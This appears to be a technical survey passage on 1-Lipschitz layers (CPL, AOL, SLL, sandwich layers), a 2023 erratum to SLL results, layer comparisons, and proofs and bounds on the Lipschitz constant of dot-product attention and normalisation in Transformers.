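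1. Expand the squared output distance: ‖h(x) − h(y)‖² = ‖Δ − 2WT⁻¹v‖² = ‖Δ‖² − 4uᵀT⁻¹v + 4vᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹v.
2. Apply the SDP condition to the last term. Replacing WᵀW by T gives at most 4vᵀT⁻¹v, so ‖h(x) − h(y)‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − 4 Σ (uᵢvᵢ − vᵢ²)/Tᵢᵢ.
3. Apply the slope restriction. Each vᵢ² is at most uᵢvᵢ and each Tᵢᵢ is positive, so the sum is non-negative and ‖h(x) − h(y)‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖².

The simplest example has one input, W = T = 1, no bias and a ReLU. Then h(x) = x − 2 ReLU(x), which is x for negative inputs and −x for positive ones, so h(x) = −|x|. The triangle inequality gives a bound of 3 on the Lipschitz constant, but the true constant is 1. The minus sign is essential, since x + 2 ReLU(x) has slope 3 for positive inputs. The skip connection also lets one residual block represent |x| up to sign, which a plain chain of ReLUs and matrices with norm at most 1 cannot do.

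More generally, suppose that the columns of W are orthonormal and T = I. Near a typical input, each ReLU stays either active or inactive, so the block reverses the directions of the columns whose ReLUs are active and leaves all directions perpendicular to them unchanged. It therefore acts as a block reflector whose reflected directions depend on the input, and it preserves the length of gradients. Other choices of W and T can shrink vectors in some directions.

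### Familiar layers as choices of T

Several layers that researchers had derived separately follow from particular choices of T.

| Choice of T | Linear layer | Residual block |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖²I, with ‖W‖ the spectral norm | spectral normalisation | convex potential layer (CPL) |
| I, with WᵀW = I enforced | orthogonal layer | x − 2Wσ(Wᵀx + b) |
| Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ \|WᵀW\|ᵢⱼ | almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | SLL with equal weights q |
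| Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ \|WᵀW\|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ | rescaled AOL | SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) |

The choice T = ‖W‖²I works because no eigenvalue of WᵀW exceeds ‖W‖². *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced the CPL, derived it instead from the gradient flow of a convex function. Two points following this flow never get farther apart. A CPL takes a single gradient step of size 2/‖W‖², the largest step that still guarantees this.

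Code for CPL usually estimates ‖W‖ by power iteration. If the estimate of ‖W‖² is 1% too low, the layer's constant can reach 1.02, and the bound for 24 such layers is about 1.6. The AOL and SLL formulas use sums instead, so they avoid this error.

Prach and Lampert introduced AOL in 2022. AOL sets Tᵢᵢ to the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW. Each diagonal entry of T − WᵀW then equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. By the Gershgorin circle theorem, every eigenvalue of this matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most that row's sum, so no eigenvalue is negative and the SDP condition holds.

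If the columns of W are perpendicular, AOL only rescales them to length 1, and the result is exactly orthogonal. Otherwise it shrinks them further. Araujo and colleagues prove that, among all T that pass the row-sum test, AOL's choice brings the rescaled WᵀW closest to the identity in the Frobenius norm. But many matrices satisfy the SDP condition without passing this test, so a better T may exist.

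### The trainable weights q

SLL extends the row-sum formula with a positive trainable number qᵢ for each column. The proof multiplies row i of T − WᵀW by 1/qᵢ and column i by qᵢ. This leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but changes the off-diagonal entries, so the Gershgorin test gives a different condition:

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ.

Every positive q gives a valid T, so an optimiser can train q together with W. Only the ratios between the qᵢ affect T.

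Take W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then WᵀW has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and with r = q₂/q₁ the formula gives

T = diag(1 + r, 2 + 1/r).

Equal weights give the AOL choice, T = diag(2, 3). Setting r = 1.618 gives T = 2.618 I. The largest eigenvalue of WᵀW is also 2.618, so this is the choice used in spectral normalisation and CPL.

Changing the ratio r lowers one entry of T and raises the other. Raising r from 1 to 1.618 increases the first entry from 2 to 2.618 and lowers the second from 3 to 2.618. In the residual block, neuron i has output weight 2/Tᵢᵢ, so the first neuron's weight falls from 1 to 0.76 and the second's rises from 0.67 to 0.76. For this W, the SDP condition requires (T₁₁ − 1)(T₂₂ − 2) ≥ 1, and the formula for T makes the left side exactly 1 for every r, so no other valid T is smaller in one entry without being larger in the other. Training the weights q can therefore increase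 some neurons' output weights only by reducing others'.

They can also improve on AOL. As a linear layer, WT^(−1/2) has a largest singular value of 1 for every r. Its smaller singular value is 0.38 under spectral normalisation and 0.408 under AOL. Setting r = 0.707 raises it to 0.414, which makes the layer slightly closer to orthogonal.

With three or more columns, choosing q cannot always recover spectral normalisation. One example is a matrix W whose columns are three vectors of length √2 in the plane, at angles of 0, 60 and −60 degrees. Since ‖W‖² = 3, T = 3I satisfies the SDP condition. But the absolute values in each row of WᵀW sum to 4, and no choice of q can bring every entry of T below 4, because the formula's absolute values remove the cancellation between positive and negative inner products.

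This loss can be large in wide layers. Suppose W is 1,024 × 4,096 with independent random entries, scaled so that each column has length about 1. Then ‖W‖² is about 9, while a typical row sum is about 103. An SLL block with equal weights would therefore start with output weights about 11 times smaller than a CPL with the same W, and be much closer to the identity. Training can narrow this gap, but it cannot make all 4,096 columns perpendicular in 1,024 dimensions.

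The row sums require little computation. For an m × n matrix W, forming WᵀW takes as many multiplications as applying W to n tokens. An SLL block applies W and its transpose once to every token, so for the matrix above and a batch of 65,000 tokens, forming WᵀW adds about 3% to the block's forward pass.

### Activations that the proof does not cover

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all have slopes between 0 and 1. GroupSort does not meet the condition, because each output depends on several inputs. MaxMin, for example, swaps the entries of a pair (a, b) when a < b. A small increase in a then changes the second output (v₂ ≠ 0) but not the second input (u₂ = 0), so v₂² ≤ u₂v₂ fails.

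Replacing ReLU with MaxMin invalidates the proof and can also make the layer itself fail to be 1-Lipschitz. With W = T = I, the block sends (a, b) to (a − 2b, b − 2a) wherever a < b, which stretches the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 3.

MaxMin can still follow an SDP-based layer because it is itself 1-Lipschitz, but bounding the Lipschitz constant of such networks with LipSDP is harder. When Pauli and colleagues rewrote MaxMin as a small residual ReLU network, LipSDP gave a bound of √2 instead of 1. They obtained tighter bounds with new inequalities that also use the fact that sorting preserves the sum of the entries in each group.

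GELU fails for a different reason. Its slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13, so the slope of x − 2 GELU(x) ranges from about −1.26 to 1.26. Dividing GELU by 1.13 is enough between two orthogonal matrices, but here the negative slopes remain and the residual block still has a Lipschitz constant of 1.23. One remedy is to add 0.13x to GELU and divide the sum by 1.26, which puts every slope between 0 and 1.

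### A more general condition

Araujo and colleagues also consider blocks with separate matrices for the skip connection and the output,

h(x) = Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b).

Their Theorem 4 proves that h is 1-Lipschitz if some diagonal matrix Λ with non-negative entries makes the block matrix with rows

(I − HᵀH, −HᵀG − WΛ) and (−GᵀH − ΛWᵀ, 2Λ − GᵀG)

positive semidefinite. With H = 0 there is no skip connection, and the condition is that of LipSDP for one hidden layer with a bound of 1.

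With H = I, the upper-left block is zero. For the matrix to be positive semidefinite, its off-diagonal blocks must also be zero, which gives G = −WΛ. This is why SLL uses the same matrix W twice. Setting T = 2Λ⁻¹ turns the remaining condition into the SDP condition. With an identity skip connection, the theorem cannot certify a block with two independent weight matrices, such as an ordinary feed-forward block. Shrinking the skip connection, for instance to H = 0.9I, allows the two matrices to be independent within limits.

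### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester solve the case without a skip connection. Their sandwich layer is

h(x) = √2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive trainable entries. The Cayley transform for tall matrices produces A and B from unrestricted parameters.

The proof again uses v² ≤ uv. Let Δ be the input change, v the change in the neurons' outputs, and p = BᵀΨv. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, the squared output change equals 2‖Ψv‖² − 2‖p‖². The slope restriction gives ‖Ψv‖² ≤ √2 pᵀΔ, so the squared output change is at most

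2√2 pᵀΔ − 2‖p‖² = ‖Δ‖² − ‖Δ − √2p‖²,

which never exceeds ‖Δ‖².

Multiplying by Ψ⁻¹ before the activation and by Ψ after it changes the shape of a function such as tanh without increasing its maximum slope. With ReLU, the two factors cancel except for rescaling the bias, so a layer without Ψ can represent the same functions by using a different bias.

Wang and Manchester also prove that a stack of sandwich layers, with a scaling factor at each end, can represent every feed-forward network for which LipSDP certifies a chosen bound. Individual weight matrices may therefore have norms well above 1, as long as neighbouring layers offset them.

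They tested how much this helps by fitting a square wave, whose jumps push a network towards the steepest slope it can reach. They then divided the steepest slope they could find by the guaranteed bound:

| Guaranteed bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

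With the bound set to 1, each AOL and orthogonal layer reached within 1% of its limit, so most of the slack came from multiplying the layers' constants. The spectral norms in the sandwich network multiplied to 65.9, although the network's guaranteed bound was 1.

### The first SLL results and the 2023 erratum

Araujo and colleagues trained SLL networks on CIFAR-10 and originally reported higher certified accuracy than all earlier 1-Lipschitz designs. For their largest network, they reported 73.3% accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy of 65.8% at radius 36/255 and 27.3% at radius 1. The two certified figures are wrong because the trained layers were not quite 1-Lipschitz.

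The error came from a routine safeguard against division by zero. The code computed qⱼ/(qᵢ + ε) instead of qⱼ/qᵢ, with ε = 0.000001. The added ε multiplies Tᵢᵢ by qᵢ/(qᵢ + ε), which has a negligible effect when qᵢ is near 1. But if training reduces qᵢ to ε, Tᵢᵢ halves and the neuron's output weight doubles. A block with a single neuron then has a Lipschitz constant of 3.

Kai Hu, who worked on *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), reported the problem by email, and Araujo and colleagues published an erratum in October 2023 with two remedies. One replaces each qᵢ with exp(qᵢ), which is always positive. The other keeps ε during training but removes it before computing certificates. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, and certified accuracy at four radii, in per cent.

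| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLL X-Large, original | 73.3 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 51.3 | 27.3 |
| SLL X-Large, exponential | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| SLL X-Large, ε removed after training | 73.2 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 21.5 |
| AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| CPL XL | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | – |
| Cayley Large | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | – |

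After the correction, SLL is still slightly better than AOL at a radius of 36/255, but AOL is better at every larger radius. On CIFAR-100, the corrected SLL is still better than AOL at all four radii.

The table is also a poor comparison of the layers themselves, because the networks used different training losses. The SLL networks used a loss with an offset that rewards larger margins. In the uncorrected experiments, doubling this offset from √2 to 2√2 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 16.3% to 29.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6%. CPL used an ordinary cross-entropy loss, which could explain much of its high clean accuracy and low certified accuracy at large radii.

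### How the layer families compare

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) removed this difference. It trained seven kinds of layer with the same convolutional architecture, loss and optimiser, and limited training time instead of the number of epochs. Every network used MaxMin between layers. The table gives the best certified accuracy (%) across model sizes at radius 36/255, after 24 hours of training on one graphics processor. Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette are small subsets of the ImageNet photograph collection.

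| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (SOC) | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| Polar factor (LOT) | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| Björck-Bowie (BCOP) | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

CPL beat SLL on all four datasets, although SLL has the additional weights q. The absolute values in the SLL formula may be part of the reason, but the study did not test this.

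Prach and colleagues favoured CPL overall because it combined high certified accuracy with modest computing needs. It trained only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, whereas the exponential layer took about three times as long. The polar-factor layer needed so much memory that its largest version did not fit on an 80 GB processor. They suggested AOL or Björck-Bowie for fast inference, since these add no computation after training. However, CPL was sensitive to how the weights were initialised, and one of the CIFAR-100 models failed with numerical errors.

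These costs carry over only partly to Transformers. The Cayley and polar-factor layers were slow and used a lot of memory largely because of their per-frequency matrices, which dense layers do not need. CPL and SLL were slower at inference because they apply two convolutions where an ordinary layer applies one. A feed-forward block already has two matrix products, so they add no extra work there.

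The main comparison left out sandwich layers, which compared well with SLL layers in Wang and Manchester's own tests. On Tiny ImageNet, a sandwich network with 39 million parameters had 24.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, against about 23% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion. The SLL figure predates the erratum, so a corrected one might be lower. On CIFAR-100, the largest SLL network still led by about one point, but it had nine times as many parameters as the sandwich network.

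The 2026 comparison by Kuang and colleagues includes sandwich layers, AOL, CPL and SLL, but it measures how well each fits its training data, not certified accuracy. They trained handwritten-digit classifiers under ten Lipschitz bounds from 10 to 100. Of the four, CPL had the lowest training loss at bounds up to 16.7, sandwich layers had the lowest from 21.5 upwards, and AOL had the highest loss at every bound. At a bound of 100, CPL's loss was about 14 times that of the sandwich network, and SLL's was about 110 times. But all these losses were tiny, and every network classified between 98.05% and 98.79% of the test digits correctly.

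The ranking changed for autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct images) trained under a Lipschitz bound of 1. CPL and SLL matched principal component analysis, the best linear method, while sandwich layers and AOL did worse. Together with the square-wave test, this result favours CPL or SLL for layers with constant 1 and sandwich layers for networks with a larger overall bound. The evidence is limited because it comes from small tasks and networks without attention.

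Kuang and colleagues also question whether SDP methods are necessary. They replace each activation with a sine and a cosine, which together preserve gradient length, and penalise the plain product of spectral norms during training. Their network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten bounds, and its autoencoders had 12% to 24% less error than principal component analysis. This agrees with Tsuzuku and colleagues' earlier finding that a loose product bound can become fairly tight when it is penalised during training.

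## Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Unlike an orthogonal or SDP-based layer, dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for every input, because it multiplies functions of its input. It computes scores from products of pairs of tokens, then multiplies the resulting weights by the tokens again. When the tokens are far apart, a tiny change in one of them can therefore alter the output greatly. Bounding the norm of the token vectors gives attention a finite constant, but usually one far above 1.

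### The two paths of the derivative

Take a single attention head and write xᵢ for token i as a column vector. The score of token i for token j is xᵢᵀAxⱼ, where A = W_QW_Kᵀ/√k and k is the key length. Softmax turns row i of the scores into the weights Pᵢⱼ, and the head computes the weighted average

mᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ

and multiplies it by W_V. If every token xⱼ moves by a small amount δⱼ, the product rule gives the change in mᵢ as

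Σⱼ Pᵢⱼδⱼ + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − mᵢ)(δᵢᵀAxⱼ + xᵢᵀAδⱼ).

The left sum is the value path, where the averaged tokens move while the weights stay fixed, and the right sum is the score path, where the weights change while those tokens stay fixed.

With P held fixed, the head is the linear map that sends X to PXW_V, and its gain in the Frobenius norm is the spectral norm of P times that of W_V. The entries in each row of P are positive and sum to 1, so the spectral norm of P is between 1 and √n. It is 1 if every weight equals 1/n. It approaches √n if all tokens put nearly all their weight on the same token, because moving that token by a distance of 1 then moves all n rows of PX by about 1. With 1,024 tokens, the value path can therefore have a gain of nearly 32 even if W_V is orthogonal.

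The score path has no such limit. The part that comes from δᵢ, the change in the token that sends the query, equals CᵢAᵀδᵢ, where

Cᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − mᵢ)(xⱼ − mᵢ)ᵀ

is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the weights in row i. If all the tokens are identical, Cᵢ is zero and changing the weights has no effect. If they are far apart, shifting a little weight from one to another moves the average a long way. For fixed weights, doubling the length of every token quadruples Cᵢ.

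### The proof

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* uses this growth to prove that no finite constant exists. If a differentiable function has Lipschitz constant L, the norm of its derivative is at most L everywhere, so finding inputs that make this norm arbitrarily large is enough. The proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number.

1. W_V and the output projection are fixed linear maps, so it is enough to study PX. The matrix A is now a single number c, which must not be zero.
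2. The derivative of output i with respect to token i is c·xᵢPᵢᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) + c·Varᵢ + Pᵢᵢ, where Varᵢ is the variance of the tokens under the weights in row i.
3. Set xᵢ = 0. Every score in row i is then 0, so every weight is 1/n, whatever the other tokens are. The first term vanishes and the derivative becomes 1/n + c·Var, where Var is the ordinary variance of the n tokens.
4. Move the other tokens apart. The variance grows without limit, and so does the derivative.

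The general proof follows the same steps for tokens with many entries and for several heads, and it covers every p-norm from p = 1 to p = ∞. Adding biases to the queries and keys does not give dot-product attention a global Lipschitz constant.

For a concrete case, take three tokens 0, a and −a, and set all projections to 1. The variance is 2a²/3, so the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is

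1/3 + 2a²/3.

This is 1 at a = 1, 67 at a = 10 and 6,667 at a = 100.

A small but finite step has much the same effect. With a = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its scores from all 0 to 0.01, 1 and −1. Its weights change from a third each to about 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and the first output moves from 0 to 5.8, about 58 times as far as the token moved. For larger a, moving the first token from 0 to 1/a moves the output by about 0.58a. The ratio of the output's movement to the token's is therefore about 0.58a², which exceeds any constant once a is large enough.

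The output stays within the range of the tokens because it is a weighted average of them. Attention is steep because this average can switch from near −a to near a while the first token moves by only a few multiples of 1/a.

Orthogonal projections do not prevent this. The projections in the example are already orthogonal, since the only orthogonal 1 × 1 matrices are 1 and −1. For higher-dimensional tokens, orthogonal W_Q and W_K limit the norm of A, but the score path multiplies A by a covariance matrix that depends on the input. Shrinking the projections by a fixed factor lowers the derivative without bounding it. An attention head can therefore lack a global Lipschitz constant even when all its weight matrices are 1-Lipschitz.

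### Bounds for tokens of limited length

On a closed and bounded set of inputs, attention does have a finite constant, since its derivative is continuous. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, give an explicit bound. Their Theorem 3.3 states that if every token has length at most R, the Lipschitz constant of one head is at most

√3 ‖W_V‖ (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^(1/2),

where the matrix norms are spectral norms. The part with R⁴ comes from the score path and the final n from the value path. For fixed R, the bound grows like √n, and for fixed n it grows like R². For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 it gives 625, compared with a true gain of 67 at that input.

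The theorem has 4n + 1 where its proof in the appendix ends with n + 1. The printed bound is therefore valid but up to about twice as large as necessary. Using n + 1 gives 346 in the example. In masked attention, which most language models use, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The corresponding theorem for this case is printed with n + 1.

The growth with √n is not just an artefact of the proof. Castin and colleagues construct inputs with n − 1 tokens at one point and a single token at another, placed so that the others put nearly all their weight on it. The value path alone then has a gain close to √(n − 1). With W_V equal to the identity, they prove that the local constant is at least

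√(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−2R²γ)),

where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. This is at least half of √(n − 1) as long as n is no larger than 1 + e^(2R²γ). In BERT and GPT-2, two language models from 2018 and 2019, R²γ was of the order of 100 to 1,000. Even at 100, the condition holds for up to about 10⁸⁶ tokens, so it excludes no real text.

There is also a bound that does not depend on n,

‖W_V‖ (1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²),

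but its exponential makes it useless at ordinary lengths. With ‖A‖R² = 10 and ‖W_V‖ = 1, it is about 15 billion. Theorem 3.3 gives about 1,100 for 1,000 tokens and remains the smaller of the two up to about 2 × 10¹⁷ tokens.

### Very long tokens

Although the bound grows with R², the gain does not grow this way for most inputs. Castin and colleagues keep n fixed and multiply all tokens by a growing factor R. For almost every choice of tokens, each token's scores have a single maximum, and softmax puts nearly all the weight on it as R grows. The variance under those weights then shrinks exponentially fast, which outweighs the factor R², so the score path's contribution vanishes. In the limit, only the value path contributes, and the gain is at most √n ‖W_V‖.

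The exceptions are inputs with tied highest scores, such as the zero token in the proof. They have measure zero, so a randomly drawn input is almost never one of them. In the scalar example with a = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.5 lowers the derivative from 67 to 0.75.

This result is weak evidence of safety under perturbation, because the steep region may be nearby. If the first token moves from 0.5 to −0.5, its output changes from 9.9 to −9.9, about twenty times as far. A certificate at 0.5 based on the local derivative, 0.75, would not account for this change. Castin and colleagues also consider the regime too simple as a model of real attention, whose rows usually have several weights clearly above zero.

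### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured the norm of the derivative at individual inputs to see how the constant behaves on real text. With 100 tokens of 768 numbers each, the matrix of derivatives has 76,800 rows and columns, so they found the norm by power iteration instead of building the matrix. They cut passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, with ten sequences for each even length.

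On real text, the local constant grew roughly like n^(1/4) in two pretrained versions of BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, so a text sixteen times as long would have about twice the constant. On inputs built to be difficult, the constant grew like √n. For BERT, these inputs had token vectors about as long as those from real text. For the untrained GPT-2, the vectors had to have length 100, against 27.7 on real text, because shorter ones gave slower growth.

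In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow faster than √n. This does not contradict Theorem 3.3, which assumes a fixed R, because GPT-2's learned position vectors make the norms of the token vectors depend on the length of the text, so R changed along with n. The n^(1/4) rate was therefore found only in particular models on short texts, and extending it to texts of many thousands of tokens would be a guess.

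### The constant of softmax

Softmax is itself a smooth function with a small Lipschitz constant. If its output is p, its matrix of derivatives is diag(p) − ppᵀ. The absolute values in row i sum to

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

which is never more than 1/2. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed its largest such row sum, so the Lipschitz constant of softmax is at most 1/2.

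Many papers had nevertheless used the value 1, and at least one had used 1/4. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the constant is exactly 1/2 in every p-norm. In the Euclidean norm with more than two outcomes, softmax approaches this value but never reaches it, because two weights would have to be exactly 1/2, leaving zero for the rest, and softmax weights are never exactly zero. For a vector of ten scores, two equal to 0 and eight equal to −20, Nair found a ratio of 0.49999995.

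Using the sharper constant instead of 1 halves any estimate of the score path. Attention is still not globally Lipschitz, because the scores entering softmax are products of tokens and the resulting weights multiply tokens again. These two multiplications produce the R² factor.

### Bounds that use the attention map

A bound for all tokens of length up to R has to allow for the worst possible weights. If the weights at a given input are known, a smaller bound is often available. Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that the derivative of one head at X has norm at most

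‖W_V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ maxᵢ ‖diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ‖),

where pᵢ is row i of P. The two terms again correspond to the value path and the score path. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, the first row is uniform, so its softmax derivative has norm 1/3. The bound comes to 134, twice the true gain.

Computing the exact norm for every row takes some work, so Yudin and colleagues also give a simple upper bound. If a row's largest weight is p₁ and its second largest is p₂, the norm is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound is small if one weight is close to 1, or if all weights are small. In a large vision Transformer, it was close to the exact norm. Yudin and colleagues use the bound as a training penalty.

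They conclude that attention must have a small local Lipschitz constant when its weights are nearly uniform or nearly concentrated on one token, but their bound does not imply this for uniform weights. With n equal weights, the softmax derivative has norm 1/n, but ‖X‖² can be as large as nR², so their product can still be R². The proof that attention is not Lipschitz relies on this case, a token whose weights are uniform over other tokens that are far apart.

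A second version of the bound avoids the extra factor of n and gives

‖W_V‖ (√n + 2√n ‖A‖R²)

for tokens of length at most R. Yudin and colleagues describe it as an improvement on Theorem 3.3 by a constant factor. That is true of the printed theorem, whose leading term is about 3.5√n ‖A‖R². With n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, however, this term falls to about 1.7√n ‖A‖R², so the older proof gives the better bound unless ‖A‖R² is below about 0.45.

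### Measuring the worst token instead of the total

The factor √n on the value path depends on the choice of norm. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, measures a change to the token matrix by the token that moves farthest, not by the Frobenius norm. An average of vectors can't move farther than the vector that moves farthest, so averaging with fixed weights has a gain of at most 1 for any number of tokens. With B as the length of the longest token, the gain of one head is at most

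‖W_V‖ (1 + 2θB²‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√k).

The number θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how evenly the weights in a row can be split into two groups. If the most even split gives one group a total weight of q, then θ = 4q(1 − q). The bound uses the largest θ among the rows. A row with all its weight on one token has θ = 0, a row with 0.9 on one token has θ = 0.36, and a row with uniform weights over an even number of tokens has θ = 1. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, θ is 8/9 and the bound is 179, while the true gain in this norm is about 68.

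This bound contains no n because of how it measures distance, not because attention is less sensitive. If each of the n tokens moves by 1, the largest movement is 1 but the Frobenius distance is √n, so converting between the norms can bring back a factor of √n. The bound still grows with the square of the token vectors' norm.

Uniform attention is the most sensitive case by this measure, but it looks like one of the least sensitive by the spectral norm of the softmax derivative. The spectral norm limits the total squared change in a row of scores to 1, so if all n scores change by the same amount in size, each can change by only 1/√n. Emadi instead limits the largest change in any score, which suits attention better because moving one query can change all the scores in its row at once.

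Training does not necessarily reduce θ. In three runs of a 774-million-parameter language model, Emadi found that the average largest weight in a row rose from 0.010 to 0.174 during the first 2,000 updates. Yet the median lower bound on θ stayed at or above 0.995 in every layer measured. A largest weight of 0.174 is concentrated compared with uniform attention over hundreds of tokens, but the row's weight can still be split almost evenly. A minority of rows became much less sensitive, with lower bounds between 0.26 and 0.58 at the fifth percentile of the middle layer. The runs covered only early training, so they do not show how θ changes later.

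### What normalisation changes

Inside a Transformer, normalisation limits the length of the tokens that attention receives. Before its learned scale and shift, layer normalisation gives every token a length of at most √d, which is 27.7 for d = 768. RMSNorm, which is common in recent language models, skips the subtraction of the mean and divides a token by √(r² + ε), where r² is the mean of its squared entries, so it has the same limit. The learned scale and shift are fixed after training, so they change the limit without removing it. A normalisation followed by attention therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant for a given number of tokens, provided that the normalisation itself has one.

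Layer normalisation does have one, because its gain peaks at 1/√ε, or 316 for ε = 0.00001. If the entries of a token have variance σ² and z is the normalised token, the matrix of derivatives is

(I − 11ᵀ/d − zzᵀ/d) / √(σ² + ε),

where 1 is the vector of ones. The matrix in brackets leaves most directions unchanged and shrinks only two, so the gain at this token is 1/√(σ² + ε). Emadi proves that, with the learned scale included, the gain never exceeds the largest scale factor divided by √ε.

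At a token with variance 4, the gain is about 0.5, so layer normalisation brings large tokens closer together. At variance 0.0001 and ε = 0.00001, the gain is about 95. For RMSNorm, the gain is 1/√(r² + ε), which also peaks at 1/√ε, but at the zero token instead of at every token with equal entries. Without ε, RMSNorm would send a tiny token and its negative to points 2√d apart, however close together they were. Setting ε = 1 would limit the gain to 1, but tokens with variance well below 1 would then stay short instead of reaching a length near √d.

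The worst cases of normalisation and attention can occur at the same input. Layer normalisation without a shift maps a token with equal entries to zero, and its gain is highest at such a token. Attention can also be steepest at a zero token when the other tokens are far apart.

For example, take a head with d = 768 and k = 64 whose query, key and value projections are the same matrix with orthonormal columns. Let one of 101 tokens have equal entries, and let the other 100 normalise to two opposite vectors of length 27.7, 50 to each. If these vectors lie along a direction that the projections preserve, the variance in that direction is about 760. Dividing by √64 gives a gain of 95 for attention, and multiplying by the normalisation's factor of 316 gives about 30,000 for the normalised head. Theorem 3.3, as printed, gives an upper bound of 3,346 for this head, or about 1.06 million with the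 normalisation included. The true constant therefore lies between 30,000 and 1.06 million, even though all the projections are orthogonal.

The learned scale factors in RMSNorm cause a further problem for orthogonal projections. Castin and colleagues note that one can fold these factors into the projections that follow. If g holds the factors, an orthogonal W_Q becomes diag(g)W_Q, which is generally not orthogonal.

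Normalisation also affects the feed-forward half of a block. For a block that normalises before each part, Emadi proves the bound

(1 + L_N L_A)(1 + L_N L_F),

where L_N, L_A and L_F are the constants of the normalisation, the attention and the feed-forward part. Suppose that the feed-forward part is 1-Lipschitz and that the normalisation has ε = 0.00001 and no learned scale. The second factor is then 317, whereas without normalisation it would be 2.

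## Fitting 1-Lipschitz layers around attention

Every part of a Transformer except dot-product attention has a 1-Lipschitz substitute. Some change only a weight matrix, while others change what the layer can compute or how it connects to adjacent layers. The examples below use tokens of width 512, eight attention heads with keys of length 64, and a feed-forward block with an inner width of 2,048.

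### The feed-forward block

An SLL replaces the feed-forward block together with its residual sum, because its formula already contains the identity.

| | Ordinary block | SLL |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | x + W₂s(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ | x − 2WT⁻¹s(Wᵀx + b) |
| Weights | 2.10 million | 1.05 million |
| Multiply-adds per token | 2.10 million | 2.10 million |
| Extra multiply-adds per update | none | 2.1 billion, to form WᵀW |
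| Lipschitz bound | 1 + the branch's constant | 1 |

A programmer who swaps in an SLL h but keeps the old residual sum gets x + h(x). This equals 2x wherever every ReLU is inactive, so the Lipschitz bound rises to 2 per block and 4,096 over twelve blocks.

Forming WᵀW takes as much computation as running the ordinary block on 1,024 tokens, which adds little to a large training batch. T is fixed after training, so software can compute it once and store it. Recomputing it for every generated token would make the block require about 1,000 times as much computation.

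The SLL has half as many weights because it uses a single matrix W, replacing W₁ with Wᵀ and W₂ with −2WT⁻¹. In an ordinary block, a neuron responds to one direction in the token and adds its output along another. An SLL neuron subtracts its output along the same direction it responds to, so it can only reduce or reverse what it detects. The SLL's Jacobian is symmetric, with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, so a single SLL cannot rotate a token.

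Some of this loss is unavoidable with any 1-Lipschitz layer. For example, a block that copies a feature from one coordinate to another, sending (a, b) to (a, b + ReLU(a)), stretches one direction by a factor of 1.618 when a is positive, so no 1-Lipschitz layer can compute it. Rotations are 1-Lipschitz, however, and adding a square orthogonal matrix after the SLL lets the block compute them again. The block then has 1.31 million weights, still fewer than the ordinary block.

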